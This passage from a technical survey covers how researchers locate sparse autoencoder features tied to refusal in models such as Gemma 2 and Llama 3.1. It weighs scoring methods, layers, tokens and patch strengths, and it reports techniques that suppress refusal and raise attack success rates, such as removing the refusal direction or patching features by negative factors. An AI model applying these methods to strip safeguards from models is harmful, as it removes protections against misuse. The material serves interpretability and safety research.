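The uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A feature that is active 10% of the time on harmful prompts and never on harmless ones carries about 0.052 bits, while one that is active 55% and 45% of the time carries about 0.007, although both differ by ten percentage points. The measure therefore gives more weight to rare, specific features than to common ones. Morise sums this measure over all features to get a distance between datasets, then chooses features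 one at a time, each time taking the one expected to bring the model's activations closest to the target. In the main experiment, which steered models towards seven kinds of question, this mostly beat a method based on contrasts, but whether it would do so for refusal is an open question.

Better-matched comparisons control for topic more directly. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares a harmful prompt under normal conditions, where the model refuses, with the same prompt under altered conditions, and reads the activations at the first generated token. Because the request is identical, features of its subject should mostly cancel out. The comparison can still pick up features related to whatever the researchers changed to create the second condition.

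Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, compare answers instead of prompts. They average each feature's activation over the tokens of refusals (μ_ref), of neutral answers to ordinary instructions (μ_neu), and of the unpatched model's own continuations of harmful prompts (μ_orig). The score is:

Δ = μ_ref − max(μ_neu, μ_orig)

A feature that averages 3.0 on refusals but 2.8 on ordinary answers, perhaps because it represents an assistant's polite tone, would score only 0.2. A feature that averages 1.5 on refusals and at most 0.2 elsewhere would score 1.3, although it is half as active during a refusal. Ding and colleagues build the refusal set from just four instructions and four fixed answers, so the score could still favour features that respond to the wording of those answers. They also adjust the score with weights that prefer certain layers and penalise generic features.

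### Correlation with the model's own behaviour

A model that refuses some harmful requests and answers others provides a contrast of its own. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, let the model reply, mark each reply as a success or a failure, and compute the Pearson correlation between that outcome y and the feature's highest activation on the generated tokens:

rᵢ = Cov(fᵢ, y) / √(Var(fᵢ) Var(y))

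The method keeps only features that correlate positively with success, which for harmful requests means refusing. One version also drops any features that don't improve results when patched. The method uses activations on generated tokens because activations on the prompt mostly reflect how the model processes its input. Several rival methods also improved when adapted to use generated tokens.

With this many features, some will correlate with refusal by chance. Cho and colleagues report 108 HarmBench samples. If the activations were independent and roughly normal, the highest correlation among 400,000 irrelevant features would be about 0.4 on a sample of that size. Real activations are neither, but the estimate shows why a high correlation isn't enough. The researchers checked for this and found that neither shuffling the outcomes nor picking features at random reproduced their gains.

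A second problem, which more data would not fix, is that some features correlate with refusal because they result from it. For example, features for apologies become active once a model has written "I'm sorry". Reading the activations at the first generated token, as *CircuitSteer* does, reduces this problem, but patching is still the only way to tell whether a feature causes refusal or results from it.

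Cho and colleagues report that correlation selects better features than mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, or Fisher information, which uses gradients. On HarmBench with Gemma 2 2B, patching the features with the highest correlation in each layer brought the success rate to 73.8%, compared with 65.4% for mutual information, 45.9% for Fisher information and 46.6% for the unpatched model. Over five random seeds, the standard deviation was 8.8 points for correlation and 14.3 for mutual information. Correlation clearly beats Fisher information here, but its lead over mutual information could easily be noise.

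### Closeness to the refusal direction

The refusal direction offers a shortcut, since researchers already know that adding or removing it changes refusal. They can rank features by the cosine similarity between each decoder direction dᵢ and the refusal direction r:

cos(dᵢ, r) = (dᵢ·r) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

Computing the cosines requires no further runs of the model. Strengthening a feature with a high cosine moves the residual stream partly along r, so there is good reason to expect an effect. The similarities are modest, though, averaging 0.23 for the features that Yeo and colleagues eventually identified with refusal itself. This is far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a feature with a cosine of 0.23 has only about 5% of its squared length along r.

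Cosine similarity does not depend on the prompt. A feature can point along r but be inactive on a given request, and then multiplying its activation does nothing. A feature that causes refusal indirectly, by activating others in later layers, doesn't have to point along r. Yeo and colleagues ranked the features of all layers together by cosine similarity, which worked on Llama 3.1 8B but failed on Gemma 2 2B. They think the ranking favoured features from the layer that the refusal direction came from.

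### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates what an actual patch would do to a given prompt. Let m be a number that measures compliance, such as the probability of "Here" as the first token minus the probability of "I". To find the effect of moving feature i from its present activation fᵢ to another value fᵢ*, a researcher would normally have to run the patched model and see how m changes, once for every feature. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate:

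effectᵢ ≈ (fᵢ* − fᵢ) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

The gradient ∂m/∂fᵢ is the rate at which m changes as the feature's activation grows. The estimate takes two ordinary runs to get f and f*, and one backward pass (the calculation also used in training) to get the gradients for all features at once.

A straight-line estimate is inaccurate where the model's response is curved, as it is for refusal on a plainly harmful prompt. Suppose the probability of refusing depends on one feature as P = 1/(1 + e^(8 − 4f)), the probability of complying is 1 − P, and the feature's activation is 4. The model then refuses almost every time. Lowering the feature to 0 makes it comply almost every time, so m = 1 − 2P rises from about −1 to about 1, an effect of 2. But the curve is almost flat at f = 4, with a gradient of −0.0027, so the estimated effect is only −0.0027 × (0 − 4) ≈ 0.01, and the formula would rank the decisive feature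 near the bottom.

Integrated gradients, a method that Yeo and colleagues took from earlier work on SAE features, corrects this by averaging the gradient over N points on the line between the two sets of activations:

effectᵢ ≈ (fᵢ* − fᵢ) × (1/N) × (sum of ∂m/∂fᵢ at the N points)

Yeo and colleagues use N = 10. In the example, this gives an average gradient of −0.5 and the correct estimate of 2.0, but it requires ten backward passes instead of one.

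Because integrated gradients moves all the features along the line together, a feature can get a high score even if patching it alone has no effect. Suppose, as before, that a model refuses when either of two features is active, and write the probability of complying as (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b go from 1 to 0. The two features each score 0.5, adding up to the total effect of 1, but patching either one alone changes nothing. The method therefore finds redundant features that a single gradient at the starting values would miss.

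The values f* usually come from a second prompt, which must match the first in length. To avoid needing a second prompt, Yeo and colleagues run the same harmful prompt with the refusal direction projected out and take f* from that run. The compliance token in m is then the first token the steered model generates. The method can therefore be used on any prompt, but the scores apply only to the kind of compliance caused by removing that direction.

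The choice of m causes more trouble because it measures only the first token of a refusal, which is many tokens long. "I" and "Here" also differ in ways other than refusal and compliance, since "Here" often introduces a list or code and "I" can begin a helpful answer. Any feature that makes one word more likely than the other gets a high score. Yeo and colleagues found that attribution patching by itself ranked features for "creativity" and "programming syntax" near the top in Gemma 2 2B, and that patching the features it selected had little effect on refusal. The score also leaves out any effect a feature has on keeping a refusal going after the first word.

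Ding and colleagues use a longer target, the opening stretch of the unpatched model's answer to a harmful prompt. They score each feature by gradient times activation, summed over that stretch. Apart from the sign, this is the attribution formula with fᵢ* set to 0, so it estimates how much zeroing the feature would reduce the model's support for that opening. They use the scores to find features that support the harmful answer, then suppress those features. This version requires the model to have started a harmful answer, so it can't explain a refusal unless it is applied to the text of the refusal.

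### Combining direction and attribution

Yeo and colleagues combine the two scores because each makes up for the other's weakness. Their procedure has three steps:

1. In each layer, they keep the ten features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction. This leaves 260 candidates in Gemma 2 2B and 320 in Llama 3.1 8B.
2. They score these candidates on a harmful prompt with integrated gradients and average each score over the prompt's tokens.
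3. They keep the 20 highest-scoring features, whichever layers they come from. To get one set for a whole dataset, they also average over prompts before choosing.

The first step removes irrelevant features, such as those for programming syntax, so that the crude first-token measure in the second step can cause fewer errors. The second step removes features that align with the refusal direction but have no influence on the model's response to the prompt. Taking ten features from every layer, instead of the best from the whole model, prevents one layer from filling the list and allows the inclusion of earlier features that trigger refusal indirectly. Most features in the final sets still came from near the layer of the refusal direction.

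The researchers found that combining the two scores suppressed refusal more reliably across the two models than using either score alone. They chose the features on the same prompts they tested them on. This suits their aim of explaining those refusals, but it doesn't show how well the features would work on new prompts. All the scores tended to do better on Llama, which the researchers attribute to its TopK SAE, but this is only a guess because the two models differ in many other ways.

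Any flaw in the refusal direction also affects which features are chosen, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that isn't among the ten closest to that direction in its layer can't be chosen, even if it has a large effect on refusal. Prakash and colleagues also start their staged search from the refusal direction, and the two papers share five authors, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

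Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, look instead for earlier features that activate the refusal direction in later layers. They wrote prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered but was close to refusing, hoping that the right feature would make it refuse. For a prompt about a laboratory experiment, they found an "infectious disease" feature that triggers refusal. Borderline prompts suit any method that uses gradients, because the response curve is steepest near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

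### Input features and output features

Most of these scores are based on when a feature is active. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this is weak evidence of what the feature does. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which affect the tokens the model writes.

To measure both, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction, after normalisation, by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked token from the list. If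 that token has rank r out of V tokens and probability p, they compute:

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the patch minus P without it.

Two features from Gemma 2 2B show the difference between input and output scores. An early feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Strengthening it a little had no effect, and strengthening it more made the model repeat "school", a word that often follows "primary". A late feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. Among 100 random features from each layer, input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores were high in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

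Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain on AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a concept, but part of that gain comes from the baseline. The benchmark's creators had reported a score of 0.191 for SAE steering at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. In their own run, Arad and colleagues got 0.293 without any filter and 0.546 with the strictest one, so the filter itself improved the score by a factor of about 1.9. At a later layer, it raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of about 1.2.

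The distinction matters for refusal because a feature that detects danger and one that produces an apology could both rank high in a comparison of harmful and harmless prompts. The output score would favour the feature that produces the apology. But it might also reject the features of most interest, because a middle-layer feature could cause refusal through later layers without promoting any particular word. Arad and colleagues found that middle-layer features typically score low on both measures. A strict output filter would also favour the last layers, which Arditi and colleagues excluded from their own search because they were concerned about merely blocking the word "I".

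*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to refusal. It takes the 300 features whose activation frequency differs most between unsafe prompts and neutral text, then drops those that barely change the model's output when clamped. This left 75 features in one Gemma condition, but all 300 in Llama 3.1 8B. Passing the filter is weak evidence that a feature affects refusal, because any change in the output counts. All 300 did raise refusal when steered strongly enough, but Khan and colleagues don't compare them with randomly chosen features, so the result may partly reflect the strength of the steering.

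### Neighbouring features

An SAE often splits a concept into several narrow features with similar directions. Ranking features one by one assumes that each stands for a separate concept, and may place one of these related features near the top and the others far down. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, looked for signs of this in three tasks: resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's knowledge, changing sentiment, and reducing toxicity. Adding more top-ranked features stopped helping after a point. They also kept the top 50 of a 100-feature selection and replaced the rest with random picks from about rank 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random versions beat the original. A few would do so by luck even if the ranking were sound, so this experiment alone is weak evidence against the ranking.

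Liu and colleagues' remedy works down an existing ranking of features. It takes the top feature, then adds the features most similar to it in decoder direction from a larger pool of high-ranked candidates. It repeats this with the next feature in the ranking until the set is full. Each neighbour's strength is multiplied by its similarity to the closest main feature, so a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.6 gets 60% of its usual strength. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the success rate for reducing toxicity from 71.3% to 75.5% when the ranking used mutual information, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% when it used differences in average activation. They did not test refusal.

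Khan and colleagues found some evidence that neighbouring features matter for refusal too. For each feature, they measured the smallest patch strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many similar decoder directions nearby generally needed a weaker patch. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 at the same layer number of the 2B model. They attribute this to the overlap between directions, which helps if the neighbours also promote refusal. A search that favours easily steered features will therefore tend to select them from crowded groups, and part of the effect attributed to one concept may come from neighbouring concepts.

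## Which layers and tokens to patch

Each SAE feature belongs to one layer, but a researcher still has to decide at which tokens to patch it and whether to patch other layers too. The location limits what a patch can affect, because information in a transformer only moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. A patch on the word "bacteria" in an early layer might produce a refusal by changing how the model processes the rest of the request. A patch on the last token before the reply, a few layers from the top, might also produce a refusal, but it can affect little except the reply's opening words.

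### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, and at a different token. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction with that at the last post-instruction token. The model can draw on the whole request at both tokens.

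Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary prompts can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At each token, they checked whether these mistakes were closer to the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused or the cluster of harmless requests that it answered. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster. At the last post-instruction token, they were closer to the harmless cluster. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

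A harmfulness direction can be computed at the last instruction token by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell them apart. They told the model what a user wanted to do and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. When the user wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

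This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, which produces a refusal in one setting and an affirmative answer in the other. A direction that only promoted words of refusal couldn't do both. The test is weaker evidence about the refusal direction. In an online discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction seems to promote words that express refusal, and that the context determines which. If so, it would push the model towards "No" whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. That would explain the "No" about the bomb, and it means the unchanged answer about the cake doesn't show that the model still represented the cake as harmless.

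Another drawback of the last instruction token is that it differs between prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at that token in 75 separately pretrained models. In 71 of them, the identity of the final token explained each prompt's projection onto the direction. If harmful prompts in a dataset tend to end in a word and harmless ones in a full stop, a difference of means will pick up the full stop. The final token could also account for some of the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found, if the harmful requests the model answered ended the same way as those it refused. It would not explain why adding the direction changes "No" to "Certainly".

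*HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and fine-tunes models to couple them, both in the prompt and in the reply.

### From harm features to refusal features

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. Yeo and colleagues used the same idea to sort SAE features. From a set of harmful questions in 11 categories, they kept the seven categories that the models refused more than 80% of the time and selected 20 features for each. Seven features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B appeared on all seven lists. The researchers called these refusal features, assuming that models refuse questions about fraud and violence by the same process, and called the rest of each list harm features.

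They then patched one group at a time while holding the other at its original values. Patching the refusal features suppressed refusal much more than patching the harm features, even harm features selected for the same category. In Llama, patching the harm features alone had little effect. The harm features may still influence refusal through the refusal features, but holding the refusal features fixed blocks that path. The experiment therefore measured only what causal mediation analysis calls the direct effect of the harm features.

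To measure the influence that passes through the refusal features, Yeo and colleagues let those features vary. They multiplied the harm features by −3 and recorded the refusal features' activation on the post-instruction tokens, where it is highest. If A is that activation without the patch and A′ is the activation with it, then:

suppression rate = (A − A′) / A

For comparison, they patched 100 times as many randomly chosen features, presumably because most features are inactive on any given prompt. They also measured the drop in the probability of "I" as the first token of the reply.

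| Model | Suppression rate, harm features patched | Suppression rate, random features patched | Fall in probability of "I", harm features patched | Fall in probability of "I", random features patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Weakening the harm features roughly halved the refusal features' activation in both models. In Llama, however, random patches alone produced a rate of 0.19, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in general.

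The comparison with random features leaves another explanation open. Yeo and colleagues chose all their candidate features for closeness to the refusal direction, and the harm features are almost as close to it (average cosine similarity 0.19) as the refusal features (0.23). Pushing the harm features below zero therefore subtracts some of the refusal direction, which could lower the refusal features even if the model never computes refusal from harm. Random features mostly lack this alignment, so a fairer control would be random features drawn from the same candidates. It would also help to weaken the refusal features and check whether the harm features stay the same.

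The division into two groups is also rough. Some features classed as harm appear in several categories, and their labels include "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences". Yeo and colleagues suggest there may be a longer chain, from harm to legality to consequences to refusal, but they haven't tested it.

### Features ten layers before the refusal direction

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi look for harm-related features without requiring them to resemble the refusal direction. They start from a rough account of refusal in three stages. The early and middle layers compute from the prompt whether to refuse. The middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across tokens. The later layers turn a strong signal into refusal text.

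To study the first stage in Gemma 2 2B, they measured R, the extent of the residual stream along the refusal direction at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt. They then computed the gradient of R with respect to the activations ten layers earlier, at layer 5. For a feature with decoder direction dᵢ, the score at one token is:

gᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

They summed this over the prompt's tokens. A high score means that strengthening the feature slightly at layer 5 should raise the refusal signal at layer 15. The researchers then strengthened the top features at the prompt's tokens but not the reply's, usually by the highest activation that Neuronpedia lists for each feature.

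For the request "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top feature was one for sexual content. Strengthening it made the model refuse and say it could not generate sexually explicit material. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, a "scam" feature made the model refuse to explain how to scam people. Adding the refusal direction to the same question also caused a refusal, but the model acknowledged that asking for payment is a legitimate business practice. The early patch seems to have changed how the model interpreted the request, while the refusal direction seems to have caused a refusal without changing that interpretation. This fits the distinction Zhao and colleagues draw.

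The model's stated reasons for refusing are weak evidence by themselves. A commenter on the post objected that models often refuse first and make up a justification afterwards. One of the researchers agreed but replied that in these cases the reasons matched the patched features. They might match anyway, since strengthening a scam feature is likely to make the model mention scams whether or not that feature triggered the refusal. The effect on R is better evidence, because three top features for the hugging prompt raised R more than randomly chosen features did.

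It is unknown how common such features are. The researcher described the three prompts as "very cherry-picked" and thought the method would rarely give interpretable features for prompts far from the border between refusal and compliance.

### Why refusal features peak after the instruction

The post-instruction tokens are the first at which the model has processed both the complete request and the marker that closes it. During instruction tuning, they always come between the request and the reply. Yeo and colleagues think this training explains why refusal features are most active there. On their account, harmful words earlier in the prompt activate harm features, and the signal then reaches the refusal features at the end of the prompt.

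Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens were deleted, and took this as a sign that refusal forms there. Yeo and colleagues saw the same fall but attributed it to the unfamiliar format, which was absent from instruction tuning. They compared the refusal features' activations with and without the tokens, and found a large drop when the tokens were missing. That comparison has the same weakness, because the shortened prompt is still unfamiliar. Patching activations at these tokens is a cleaner test because it leaves the prompt intact. Kumar and Ahuja searched for the patches that best restore refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method mostly chose instruction tokens in the early layers and shifted towards punctuation and post-instruction tokens in the middle layers.

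In Gemma 2 2B, harm features can also be active on the post-instruction tokens. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the features influence the reply directly from there, which would explain why patching them had more effect in Gemma than in Llama. Activations on these tokens also tend to be large enough to hide which word of the request first activated a feature. To find that word, the researchers excluded the post-instruction tokens and took the remaining token with the largest effect, which was "overdosing" for a "risky behavior" feature.

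### Choosing the layers

Most researchers use the layer with the most effective refusal direction as a reference point, and different groups find it in similar places. *What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) and *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026), both listed in the table, examine how steering works inside the model.

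| Model | Number of layers | Layer of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 13 (Siu and colleagues), 15 (Yeo and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues), 16 (Prakash and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11 (Yeo and colleagues), 13 (Prakash and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 20 (Cheng and colleagues) |

All of these layers are between about a third and two-thirds of the way up the model. Small differences may come from the prompts, the scoring or the way researchers number the layers. The best token varies more. Cheng and colleagues got their best direction from the last token of the prompt in Gemma 2 2B, but from the fourth-last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth-last in Qwen 3 8B.

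The best layer for a concept patch may differ from the best layer for the refusal direction. To change how the model interprets the request, a researcher needs to patch an earlier layer, so that later layers can still respond to the change. Lee, Breck and Arditi used layer 5 because it was neither very early nor close to the refusal direction, but they call the choice arbitrary.

The earliest layers are a poor place to patch. Prakash and colleagues left layers 1 and 2 out of their search because they found that features there typically encode grammar and that removing them produced broken text. Results from Siu and colleagues suggest that skipping these layers loses little. In four models, they could suppress refusal without removing the refusal direction from any attention or MLP block below layer 4, counting from zero. However, a feature in those layers could still affect refusal indirectly,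 without writing along the refusal direction.

Patching a single layer is easier to interpret because every later change results from that patch. But it can fail if later layers write the same information again, or if their features compensate for the ones removed. Choosing features from several layers, as Yeo and colleagues do, makes both problems less likely.

The drawback is that patches in different layers interact. Suppose a feature in layer 10 activates a feature in layer 14, whose activation is normally 4, and the researcher multiplies both activations by −1. Patched alone, the layer 14 feature goes from 4 to −4, a change of −8. If the layer 10 patch reduces that feature to 1, the layer 14 patch changes it by only −2, and if the layer 10 patch reduces it to 0, the layer 14 patch does nothing. The combined effect is therefore not the sum of the separate effects. Clamping avoids this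 particular problem because it sets the layer 14 feature to the same value whether or not layer 10 is patched.

### Choosing the tokens

Yeo and colleagues exclude the start-of-text token, whose activations are abnormally large and, they found, uninformative. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations on this first token are the same for every prompt and carry no information about the request. Features active on it could still get high attribution scores, because projecting out the refusal direction may change very large activations a lot. Kumar and Ahuja ignore all the template tokens before the request, since these are also the same for every prompt.

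Which of the remaining tokens to patch depends on the research question. Lee, Breck and Arditi patch only the prompt because they want to change how the model interprets the request without directly steering what it writes. The patch still affects the reply through attention, but any refusal comes from the model's own processing of the altered prompt.

To control refusal, most researchers patch every token, including each new token of the reply. Yeo and colleagues report that patching only the prompt is less effective. A refusal takes many tokens, and a model that has begun to comply can still refuse later in the reply. Patching every token continues to influence the model throughout the reply, but it can also distort text unrelated to the decision to refuse. Researchers also learn little from it about where the refusal came from. Kumar and Ahuja attribute the practice of patching every token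 partly to selection methods that average over tokens and so don't show which ones matter.

A compromise is to patch only the first few tokens of the reply, which Ding and colleagues use to score features in *REINS*. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but", those words become part of its input and make it likely to continue refusing without further patches. The model then generates the rest of the reply normally, apart from what attention carries over from the patched tokens. But such a patch comes too late to change how the model processed the request, so it can show that a feature starts refusals without showing that the feature is involved in recognising harm.

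### From the patched layer to the output

Siu and colleagues study how the refusal signal builds up before the chosen layer. In Gemma 2 2B, 27 components write to the residual stream before that layer, namely the initial token embedding and the attention and MLP blocks of 13 layers. The researchers projected the refusal direction out of the outputs of individual components rather than out of the whole residual stream. They discarded components one by one for as long as the attack success rate held up.

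They ended with 13 of the 27 components in Gemma and between 28% and 38% in the other three models. Editing only these gave 88% to 101% of the effect of projecting the direction out of the residual stream at the chosen layer. Editing only the discarded components gave attack success rates of 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi-4 Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral Small and 34.6% in Qwen 3 4B. So the refusal signal is fairly concentrated in the first two models and more redundant in the others. The Gemma set is not very sparse, since it contains nearly half the components. The scores come from Llama Guard 3, so they may include some broken replies.

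Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. This fits the idea that attention gathers evidence of harm from the request and moves it to the tokens that follow the request. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLP blocks in Qwen contributed negatively.

A narrower edit can also do less damage. Projecting the direction out of every earlier component in Phi-4 Mini lowered its MMLU score by 22.4 points and its GSM8K score by 28.1. Editing only the selected components, with about half of the vector's entries, lowered each score by less than 2 points.

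Cheng and colleagues follow the effect from the steered layer to the output. They treat the model as a network of connections, each running from one component's output to a later component's input, and ask how few connections can carry the effect of a refusal vector. Let m be the logit of the token that the steered model would write next, minus the logit of the token that the unsteered model would write. If steering can act only through a set of connections C, its faithfulness is:

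faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the set of all connections after the steered layer and ∅ is the empty set, which is equivalent to no steering. About 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. The remaining connections had almost no faithfulness.

Cheng and colleagues also trained vectors in two other ways. These vectors used largely the same connections, although their cosine similarities with each other and with the difference of means were only 0.10 to 0.42. A vector can therefore point well away from the refusal direction and still act through largely the same connections. This may also be true of SAE features, but they did not test any.

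The researchers also blocked parts of the path during steering and measured how much less often steering then suppressed refusal on harmful prompts or induced it on harmless ones, averaged over the three models. Attention scores determine how much a token takes from each earlier token, and values determine what it takes.

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of effect, in percentage points |
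|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.8 |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 |

In Gemma, steering brought the attack success rate on harmful prompts to 80%. The rate was 74% with the attention scores frozen, but only 6% with the values frozen. Steering seems to work mainly by changing the values that attention passes on, and much less by changing the attention scores. One attention head in Gemma turned all three kinds of refusal vector into a direction that promotes words like "forbidden". Cheng and colleagues suggest applying the same calculation to SAE features.

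The small role of the scores partly follows from adding the same vector at every token. If aₛ is the score that a later token gives to token s, and the matrix V turns activations into values, then leaving out normalisation, the head's output is:

a₁Vh₁ + a₂Vh₂ + …

Adding v to every activation changes the head's output by (a₁ + a₂ + …)Vv. The attention scores always sum to 1, so the change is Vv regardless of how they are distributed. If a researcher patches only token 2, the change is a₂Vv, and a head that gives token 2 a score of 0.01 passes on only a hundredth as much. The effect also depends on the scores when a researcher zeroes or multiplies a feature, because this changes each token by a different amount. For such patches, attention scores could matter much more than these experiments suggest, and two equally strong patches at different tokens could have very different effects.

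## How strong the patch should be

The patch has to be strong enough to change the reply, but not so strong that it ruins it. Researchers usually look for this strength by trial and error, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls ad hoc. They have to choose a rule for setting the feature's activation, and most rules also require them to choose a number.

### Four rules

In the table, f is the feature's activation before the patch and f* is its activation at the matching token of a comparison run. The researcher chooses c, k or a.

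| Rule | New activation | Patch strength δ |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from a comparison run | f* | f* − f |
| Clamp to a constant | c | c − f |
| Multiply by a factor | kf | (k − 1)f |
| Add an amount calibrated on sample refusals | f + aΔ | aΔ |

Copying activations from a comparison prompt requires no tuning, but the patch can't go beyond what that prompt produces. The calibrated rule, from Ding and colleagues, bases each patch on Δ, their score for finding refusal features. Δ is high when a feature is more active on sample refusals than on other answers. Features that are more specific to refusal therefore get larger patches, and a single number, a, scales all the patches.

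Multiplying can weaken a feature that is already active, but it can't induce refusal on a harmless prompt. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features have little or no activation on such prompts, and multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero. They therefore multiply to suppress refusal and clamp to induce it. A huge factor could raise a weak activation, but it would make strong ones extreme. If a feature's activation is 0.01 on a harmless request and 4 on a harmful one, raising the first to 4 takes a factor of 400, which would raise the second to 1,600. O'Brien and colleagues did make Phi-3 Mini refuse more safe prompts with factors of 100 to 1,000, but they appear to have multiplied the encoder's raw value, before the TopK step sets weak features to zero.

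### The same number in different models

O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs for Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B in the same way and at the same layer. Clamping a refusal feature at 4 changed little in Phi-3 Mini, but in Llama it cut MMLU accuracy from 68% to 28% with one refusal feature and to 40% with another. The two models' activations are on different scales, so a clamp value should be judged relative to the values a feature normally takes. Multiplying the activation by a factor avoids this problem, but models can still differ in sensitivity. Yeo and colleagues settled on a factor of −3 for Gemma 2 2B and −1 for Llama, which change an activation f by −4f and −2f respectively. They suggest that Llama is more sensitive because of its size, but with only two models this is a guess.

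The length of the residual stream matters too. A patch moves the activation by δ times the length of the decoder direction, so its relative size is:

relative size = |δ| × ‖d‖ / ‖h‖

A patch of fixed strength δ changes a short token vector proportionally more than a long one. In Gemma 2 2B, a token's vector has 2,304 entries. If their root mean square (RMS) is 1, the vector has length √2304 = 48, and a patch of strength 12 along a unit-length direction is a quarter of that. If the RMS is 10, the same patch is only 2.5% of the length. One alternative is to make δ proportional to the RMS. Another is to choose the δ that changes the feature's raw encoder value by a fixed amount Δ. If eⱼ is row j of the encoder matrix, adding δdⱼ changes that value by δ(eⱼ·dⱼ), so δ = Δ/(eⱼ·dⱼ). *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compared both methods with a fixed strength.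 Scaling by the RMS gave the best average score from a language-model judge, but a fixed strength often produced more large changes, and the paper used a fixed strength of 5 for its main analyses.

The size of a patch also depends on how the SAE is scaled, because some SAEs have unit-length decoder directions and others don't. When every Llama Scope feature gets the same δ, features with longer directions get larger patches. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between the length of a Llama feature's direction and the size of its effect. Morise had to use coefficients of up to 300 with Gemma Scope, a far wider range than with an SAE trained for Llama, and attributes this to differences in normalisation. Dictionary size mattered less in one comparison by Khan and colleagues. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the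 smallest strength that raised refusal by ten percentage points averaged 3.39 with both 16,000 and 65,000 features.

Depth did matter in their experiments. With strengths up to 20, 3% of features at layer 20 of the 9B model never reached the ten-point rise, compared with 46% at layer 36. The residual stream's norm usually grows with depth, which may be part of the reason, and a late patch also has fewer layers left to act through.

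Finally, a strength applies to each feature, layer and token separately. Patching twenty features at −3 is a much larger edit than patching one at −3, and patches in several layers can add up or partly cancel. The number of patched tokens also matters. Morise patched a single token while feeding Llama a prepared text and found that little of the resulting shift in activations carried over to the next token. A strength tuned for patching the whole reply may therefore be too weak for a single token.

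### A dose-response series

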